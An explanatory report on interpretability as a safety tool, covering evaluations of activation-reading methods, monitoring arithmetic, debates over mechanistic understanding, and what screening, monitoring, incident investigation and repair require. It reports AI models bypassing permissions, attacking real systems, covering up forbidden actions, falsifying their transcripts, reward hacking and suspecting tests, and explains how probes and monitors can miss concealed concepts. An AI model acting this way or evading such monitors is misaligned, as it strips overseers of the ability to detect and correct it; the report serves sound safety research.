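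CHIVE's tests did not cover the Jacobian lens, but a reader who commented on Nanda's review had tried it on a small model that silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a program that only counts words, weighting rare ones more heavily. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. This was one informal test, but its result supports the same point about baselines as the DeepMind work.

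Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model draws on knowledge of its own internals when it predicts its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on nearly 37,000 claims about how it behaves. Its predictions on new claims then came within 0.03 AUROC of those that Claude Opus 4.8 made from the transcript. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same kind of data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. The training had taught Qwen how it tends to behave, which another model could learn equally well.

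### Simple behaviours and claims about belief

CHIVE calls its evaluation a proxy. The evaluation's answers come from rerunning the model with an edited prompt, so anyone who can run the model can get them without an interpretability tool. Developers most want internal readings when no such check exists, such as when they suspect a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a more distinct internal representation of what it is doing, which would give the tools more to find. CHIVE's investigator also examines only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses, so it would have excluded Kimi's habit of bypassing the type checker, at 13%.

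The design also favours the transcript because every true claim concerns an edit to the prompt, so the cause is always in the text the agent reads. The results therefore can't show how the tools would perform when the cause is training rather than something in the conversation. They also don't apply to circuit tracing or to interventions such as steering, which the researchers excluded. Activations alone may not contain the causal link, in which case finding it would require the weights or a circuit. The link might also be there, but need better tools to extract it.

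Even so, the researchers consider failure on simple, checkable behaviours a bad sign for harder cases. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues apply this concern to the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. The cards often use internal readings to support statements about what a model believed, such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Taken literally, this statement describes a state and predicts nothing, but it reassures a reader only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it considered the bypass illegitimate. Reading the model's activations doesn't test that counterfactual claim.

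Investigators often take these readings after the model has acted, which also makes them hard to interpret, because a representation of having deceived someone is different from an intention to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues want investigators to test causal claims based on readings by changing the prompt or the activations, though they admit that a clean test is often hard to design. Until a claim has been tested this way, they would treat it as only suggestive.

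They also point out that most system-card case studies don't compare the readings with what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the tool contributed. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview hid the fact that it had seen an answer, its written remarks already pointed to concealment. The 44 actions in which the descriptions contradicted Mythos 5's written reasoning are better candidates for something the transcript missed, but the contradiction also makes them harder to confirm.

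### What a clean reading shows

A developer who scans a model and finds nothing alarming can't conclude that nothing is wrong, because something may be present that the scan doesn't show. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, gave this warning about the Jacobian lens when Heaven interviewed him for MIT Technology Review in July 2026. McGrath had tried the lens and welcomed it, but he compared it to an X-ray and said people really want the *Star Trek* tricorder, a fictional scanner that shows everything. "For auditing, you probably want more of a guarantee," he said.

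Nanda's review gives an example of what the Jacobian lens can miss because it is limited to single tokens. Nanda and his students Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases, and noticed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens appeared on ambiguous text, such as a line that looked like prose but turned out to be verse, and became less common when the researchers added words that made the genre clear. Steering against them made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same thing, but a lens could not show it because they have no single token for it. The finding is preliminary.

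The lens can also miss the processing behind well-practised behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude could still hold a normal conversation when researchers prevented it from using the representations the lens picks out, although it lost its more advanced abilities.

Every tool has gaps of this kind, so the value of a clean reading depends on how likely the tool was to detect the problem if it existed. Developers can measure the detection rate on planted quirks, but these are easier to find than natural ones, so the rate may not apply to both. Training can also make a probe less reliable. Astral Codex Ten explains that if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a concept, the model may come to represent the concept along different directions. The probe then finds nothing, even though the model still uses the concept.

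### Ten million transcripts

Even a detector with a known, high detection rate produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. In an invented example, a company scans 10 million transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. The scan detects 95% of the bad transcripts and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
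| Harmless transcripts | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of the 10,095 alarms, 95 are real, or about 0.9%. If the company treated every alarm as proof of misbehaviour, it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, because that is how rare the bad transcripts are.

The scan is still valuable because it reduces 10 million transcripts to about 10,000 and keeps nearly all of the bad ones. A slower method can then examine the remaining transcripts. CHIVE's investigations cost about $1.90 each in charges for the investigator model. At that price, following up every alarm would cost roughly $19,000, compared with $19 million for all 10 million transcripts. Long agent transcripts would cost much more to investigate, which would make the initial scan even more useful.

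Suppose the follow-up, which reruns each case with parts of the prompt changed, confirms 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. About 90 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read. This assumes the two stages make different mistakes. If the scan flags fictional stories about fraud and the follow-up confirms them too, the follow-up removes fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests.

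The same scan is far more informative about a transcript that investigators already suspect. If they think a transcript has a 50% chance of being bad, an alarm raises that to 99.9%, and a clean result lowers it to about 5%. For a transcript picked at random, an alarm raises the probability from one in 100,000 to just under 1%.

The five bad transcripts that the scan missed never reach the second stage. The company could investigate a random sample of the transcripts the scan didn't flag, but a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including any of the five. Even if the scan had missed all 100 bad transcripts, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one.

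## Does safety work need a full mechanistic account?

Checking more transcripts makes missed cases less likely, but it can't rule out hidden faults. Researchers disagree about whether safety work has to rule them out, and therefore about how much of a model people need to understand. Some want to recover the model's computation as completely as they can. Others think readings and tested causes are enough for most purposes, and several doubt that a complete account is possible.

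### Amodei's case for an internal diagnosis

Amodei starts from the possibility that training gives a model an unintended tendency to deceive. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of honesty, because a skilled deceiver and an honest model would both behave acceptably.

Passing behavioral tests can be weak evidence that a model is honest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that 95% of deceptive models and 99% of honest ones pass the tests. After the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is still 9.6%. Now suppose a scan detects 80% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A clean scan would lower the chance from 10% to about 2%.

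Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He would bet on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years, but Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" well before then, by 2027. He didn't want governments to require scans yet, because nobody could say what such a law should require. He proposed instead that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, and that governments use export controls on chips to give the research more time.

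The scan's error rates are hard to measure because a developer needs models whose honesty is already known. Amodei cites an auditing game in which several teams found a planted fault, some with the help of interpretability tools. But planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, and in April 2025 he could not point to any solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings.

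The incidents of 2026 have since provided some evidence of that kind, and investigators got most of it from transcripts. This counts against the idea that only an internal diagnosis can expose a model's intentions. In Amodei's defence, transcripts are most revealing when a model writes down what it is doing, so they can't show how often a more careful model escapes notice. He argues that each advance makes problems easier to diagnose, and even an imperfect scan is useful if it catches some of the models that pass the behavioural tests. His argument therefore supports a reliable diagnosis, which may require much less than explaining everything the model computes.

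### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers are looking for the wrong kind of explanation. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short description captured what the model does, they reason, developers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same thing.

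A short description could capture the main patterns, but it would leave out unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those situations. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. They also compare models with people, who often can't explain why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice.

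They also criticise the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They found components that seemed to perform the task, but these worked less well when the question format changed slightly. In 2021, another team found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished in a different collection of text.

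Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems without tracing each molecule. Their essay recommends representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop for finding directions for concepts such as honesty. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the whole matters more than any single part. They think the MRI comparison also supports them, since a brain scan shows which regions are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron.

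A model's size is a strong argument against finding a single short explanation of all of it, but few researchers expect to find one. Programmers can find and fix a fault in the Linux kernel by reading the relevant part, even though nobody can hold the whole kernel in mind. A short explanation can also reveal unusual cases. OpenAI explained in a few sentences how a model counts brackets, and used that explanation to correctly predict that the model would fail on long lists. But the model was tiny, and the researchers had chosen a task that looked simple.

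The top-down approach also has a problem, because knowing what a direction seems to represent isn't enough to predict what it does. For example, steering an early version of Claude Mythos Preview toward "peaceful" made it more destructive. Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that developers need to measure the effect of a change, which they can do without identifying a circuit. That is true for the situations they measure, but if the model detects that it is being tested, the top-down approach has the same problem as Amodei's.

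### Partial understanding, tested on real tasks

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose to work directly on problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI, choosing those where their skills give them an advantage. They would measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which have measurable results and stand in for problems that researchers can't yet test directly. For example, finding a secret that researchers have trained a model to keep might stand in for finding one the model learned by itself.

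The team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought, probing and steering, and designs something more complicated only when these fail. This fits its earlier finding that a linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also accept curiosity-driven research, but recommend that it start in a setting likely to be useful, have a time limit and end with a proxy task that tests the findings.

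Nanda once hoped for much more. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for an 80,000 Hours podcast, he now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In the interview, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, which he describes as simple and boring but effective. He wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

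A portfolio of methods is stronger when the methods fail in different cases. Suppose three methods each miss 20% of dangerous models. Together they miss only 0.8% (0.2³) if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same models. A probe and a natural language autoencoder that read the same layer could easily miss the same models. Measuring this overlap requires models already known to be dangerous.

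*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging tools by whether they improve a chosen metric. It describes the older programme as a long-term bet that real understanding would prove useful in ways nobody could specify in advance. A proxy task rewards progress on a problem someone has already thought of. If researchers drop every line of work that doesn't beat a simple baseline within a few months, they may lose the work that would have revealed a problem nobody was looking for.

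The allowance for curiosity answers part of this. Nanda and colleagues can also point out that ambitious work needs external tests just as much, since sparse autoencoders did well on their standard metrics but missed most of the features in an artificial network. But a time limit will favour questions that researchers can answer quickly, and they can't explain an entire network quickly.

### The defence of the ambitious programme

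Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, thinks the ambitious programme is far from dead. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defines its goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, and argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on. He points to steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and match the network more rigorously.

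His first point matters most when different mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model refuses to blackmail someone in a test. The refusal may have come from the idea that blackmail is wrong or from the idea that the situation is a test, and a reading that finds both ideas active doesn't show which one caused the refusal. Researchers can intervene on each idea, but other parts of the network may compensate, or the intervention may disturb something unrelated. If they knew the steps that led to the refusal, they could predict what the model would do when either idea was absent, including in situations they hadn't tried.

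A second argument is that reverse engineering might identify new safety problems and even anticipate those of more powerful future models, a hope Elhage and colleagues expressed in a 2021 paper that helped found the field. Knowledge of how networks in general store and combine information may be more useful for this than tools tuned to detect today's faults.

Basic findings have sometimes had unplanned uses, which supports the idea that the benefits of understanding are hard to predict. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists several improvements to AI models that came from interpretability research. The discovery of *induction heads*, attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for a rival kind of language model. Research on how vision transformers use spare positions to store information led to improvements in those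 models. However, these benefits were in performance rather than safety.

The strongest objection is that a full mechanistic account may come too late. The clearest circuits come from small weight-sparse models, which Gao and his colleagues don't expect to match the leading ones. If developers deploy very capable systems before the research matures, a correct account of a small model will be of limited use. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the company Goodfire, is more hopeful. It expresses confidence that people can build tools for designing AI systems intentionally, but leaves open whether they can do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. That confidence is based on progress so far, and the rate of progress depends heavily on how tangled networks are.

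### Are networks already legible?

Much of the pessimism about reverse engineering comes from superposition, because researchers have to untangle a network's concepts before they can study anything else. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped produce.

Cammarata now thinks one neuron responds to both cars and cats because they share a V shape. He also reconsiders a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. He now writes that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

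He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network, but found 99–100% of them easy to interpret in the retrained one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as cars of many kinds, which split into particular types of car in larger versions. This is evidence against the idea that small networks have to pack unrelated things together, since the smallest versions would then have mixed them the most.

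Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise through what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect more things in small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A similar project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools, and Cammarata warns that the 90% estimate depends on how much weak activity researchers count and what they regard as a single job.

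Two other studies from November 2026 support parts of his case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to another about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases, so it isn't mixing two unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

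The other study comes from Cammarata's own company. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. When they removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, a result that testingthewaters (2026) highlights in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

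An average like this can hide rare failures. A rise of 2.9% could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or no change in 99 passages out of 100 and a loss nearly four times as high in the other one. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual cases applies here, as does their example of the BERT neuron whose pattern vanished on different text. As testingthewaters points out, people wanted interpretability partly because models do unexpected things in new situations, so descriptions need to hold there too.

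Several researchers think Cammarata's findings change less than readers have assumed. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems easier. He isn't hostile to the field, and he lists its successes. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture significantly. Hilton, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much depends on combinations of neurons.

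Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can describe, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's overall working people understand. A network's behaviour depends on how its neurons act together, and a network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs. Errors in the descriptions also accumulate. If each description is right 97% of the time and a computation passes through 20 neurons, the chance that all 20 descriptions are right is only about 54% (0.97²⁰), assuming independent errors.

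Readable neurons would still be an advance. Researchers could study the network itself instead of a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, which would remove one source of error. They would have a good list of the network's parts but would still have to explain what those parts do together.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change of direction much like DeepMind's (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the root causes of unwanted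 behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason is that developers already need this help. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic has to explain such incidents to the public. Lindsey notes that investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances drove its decision. They need to read the model's internal state to answer the first question and identify causes to answer the second, but they don't necessarily need a complete account of its algorithm for either.

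Another reason is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens inside the network, people who read only the transcript will miss more of it. Lindsey therefore wants better tools for inspecting activations directly, and wants to evaluate and deploy them.

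The finding about Mythos 5.2 concerns what the model can do, and doesn't show that it hides harmful plans in this way. A less informative transcript also doesn't make the alternatives more accurate. In CHIVE's tests, tools that read activations added nothing to what an agent could learn from the transcript. These tools may look better on models that write less down, but only because they would be compared with less informative transcripts.

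Tests are also becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That leaves developers with very few test runs in which the model had no such suspicion. The figure can't be compared directly with the 7.6% of turns that showed evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, because the tests and counting methods differed.

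Amodei's main worry, that developers can't rely on outward behaviour, therefore looks more serious than it did in 2025. His company has responded by putting diagnosis ahead of complete decomposition. Lindsey's team also now studies models at several levels of abstraction, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. The three groups still differ over how much basic research to keep, but all now expect most immediate safety work to use partial methods.

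### What each safety task requires

How much a developer needs to understand a model depends on the task. The table lists five common tasks and the least demanding kind of understanding that could work for each.

| Task | What the developer needs to know | Least that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before release | Does the model show signs of a known problem? | A reading, plus an intervention if the model suspects a test |
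| Live monitoring | Does someone need to check this action now? | A reading |
| Explaining an incident | What made the model do this? | A tested cause |
| Repairing a fault | What change will stop it, and what else will change? | A tested cause, plus new tests afterwards |
| Guaranteeing that a fault is absent | Could any input produce it? | Apparently an algorithm |

### Screening and monitoring

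Developers screen a model for signs of trouble before they release it, and a reading can provide those signs. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the natural language autoencoder indicated that the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, agents with this tool investigated deliberately misaligned models better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the training data. These models had planted faults, so the benchmark shows what the tool can find under favourable conditions.

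Once a model nearly always suspects a test, detecting the suspicion helps little. At the institute's figure of 96%, only about 40 of 1,000 test runs would be free of suspicion, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways, such as having simpler scenarios. Comparing them with the other 960 wouldn't show what the suspicion changed. The developer needs to know how the model would behave without the suspicion, which is a causal question.

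Researchers can approach this question by steering the model away from the idea of a test, as in the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in that model helped change his mind. The researchers had no complete account of how the model recognised a test, but they did need to check what else the steering changed, because its side effects might cause the model to misbehave.

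Live monitoring requires less understanding but more speed. The monitor only has to pick out actions that someone should check, so it can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system whose first layer consists of activation probes, which give fast readings. Slower methods then work out what happened. A model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond.

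Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a distinct internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded instead of doing the task as intended. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time. This supports Nanda's enthusiasm for probes, though Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has an interest in the result. Probes need a clear target, so these can't be expected to catch misconduct that has a different internal signal.

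Sometimes a monitor doesn't need to look inside the model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Henry supports this kind of monitoring but distinguishes it from reading what a model computes. Some of those agents had learned to falsify their transcripts, and a monitor that reads only transcripts depends on evidence the agents can alter. A model can't edit its activations as easily as it edits a log, though training can change what they reveal.

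### Explaining and repairing

An investigator explaining an incident needs to know which factors made a difference. Some of these lie outside the model, so even a complete account of its weights would not reveal them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's cybersecurity incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

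Comparing incidents can help separate such factors. In one of the incidents above, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by mistake. In another, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the same model was deliberately given internet access and still took a series of unauthorised actions. The setup error therefore can't fully explain the model's conduct. Both tests ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the comparison can't show what the model would do with them in place.

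Henry thinks investigators of the attack on Hugging Face lacked important evidence about the main model's internal state. He searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. As far as the reports show, nobody read that state during the attack or afterwards, and he argues that this is why it looked unreadable. He acknowledges that the tools are young, and quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods.

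Readings could have helped METR judge whether the agents' written reasons matched their internal states, particularly in transcripts that the agents had altered. To determine which reason drove the attack, METR would also have needed to rerun the model, which was no longer possible. Keeping the model available for tests would probably have helped the investigation more than a complete circuit diagram of some other model.

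Developers can fix a fault by correcting its cause, without acting on the mechanism that the cause set off. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, researchers traced the problem to mismatched training examples. Correcting such examples doesn't require knowing every step by which the model chooses a language. Developers can also change a model's representations directly. AI Frontiers lists uses of representation engineering, including making models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and removing knowledge that could help with both legitimate research and building weapons.

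Checking that a repair worked is harder. Training that reduces the signs of deception may have reduced the deception itself, or may have taught the model to represent it differently. Developers can test the repaired model with methods they didn't use in the repair, and can check for damage to unrelated abilities. A mechanistic account would make the check much stronger, because it could show whether the old pathway is gone or just inactive on the test prompts.

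### Guaranteeing that a fault is absent

Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. Filters can stop known jailbreaks, but people currently discover new ones only by trying them. Blocking all jailbreaks is a different kind of task from the other repairs because it includes inputs that nobody has seen.

Testing can't support such a claim. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads one particular sequence of eight tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, and a developer will almost certainly never try the one that triggers the misbehavior. Testing can put an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves on ordinary inputs. If it behaves well in three million independent tests, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once per million inputs of that kind. This bound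 doesn't apply to inputs from an attacker who is searching for the exception.

A reading covers only one run of the model, and a causal finding covers only the conditions that the investigator varied. An algorithm describes what the network does with every possible input. Someone who knew the whole algorithm could look for a step that responds to the secret sequence without having to guess the sequence first. This is the best reason to keep pursuing a full mechanistic account.

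The account would have to be more complete than any current method can achieve for a large model. The step that matters could be hidden in an error node of an attribution graph, or in one of the 2–4% of neuron poles that Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand. Someone would also have to define the fault precisely enough to search for it, which is feasible for a secret sequence of tokens but much harder for deception, because deception can take many forms. And if people can't hold the account in their heads, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, a computer would have to check it.

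Developers can sometimes guarantee a safe outcome without understanding the model. A model with no connection to the internet can't upload malicious software to a public site, whatever its weights contain. This guarantee holds only if the model is actually isolated, and in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents it wasn't.
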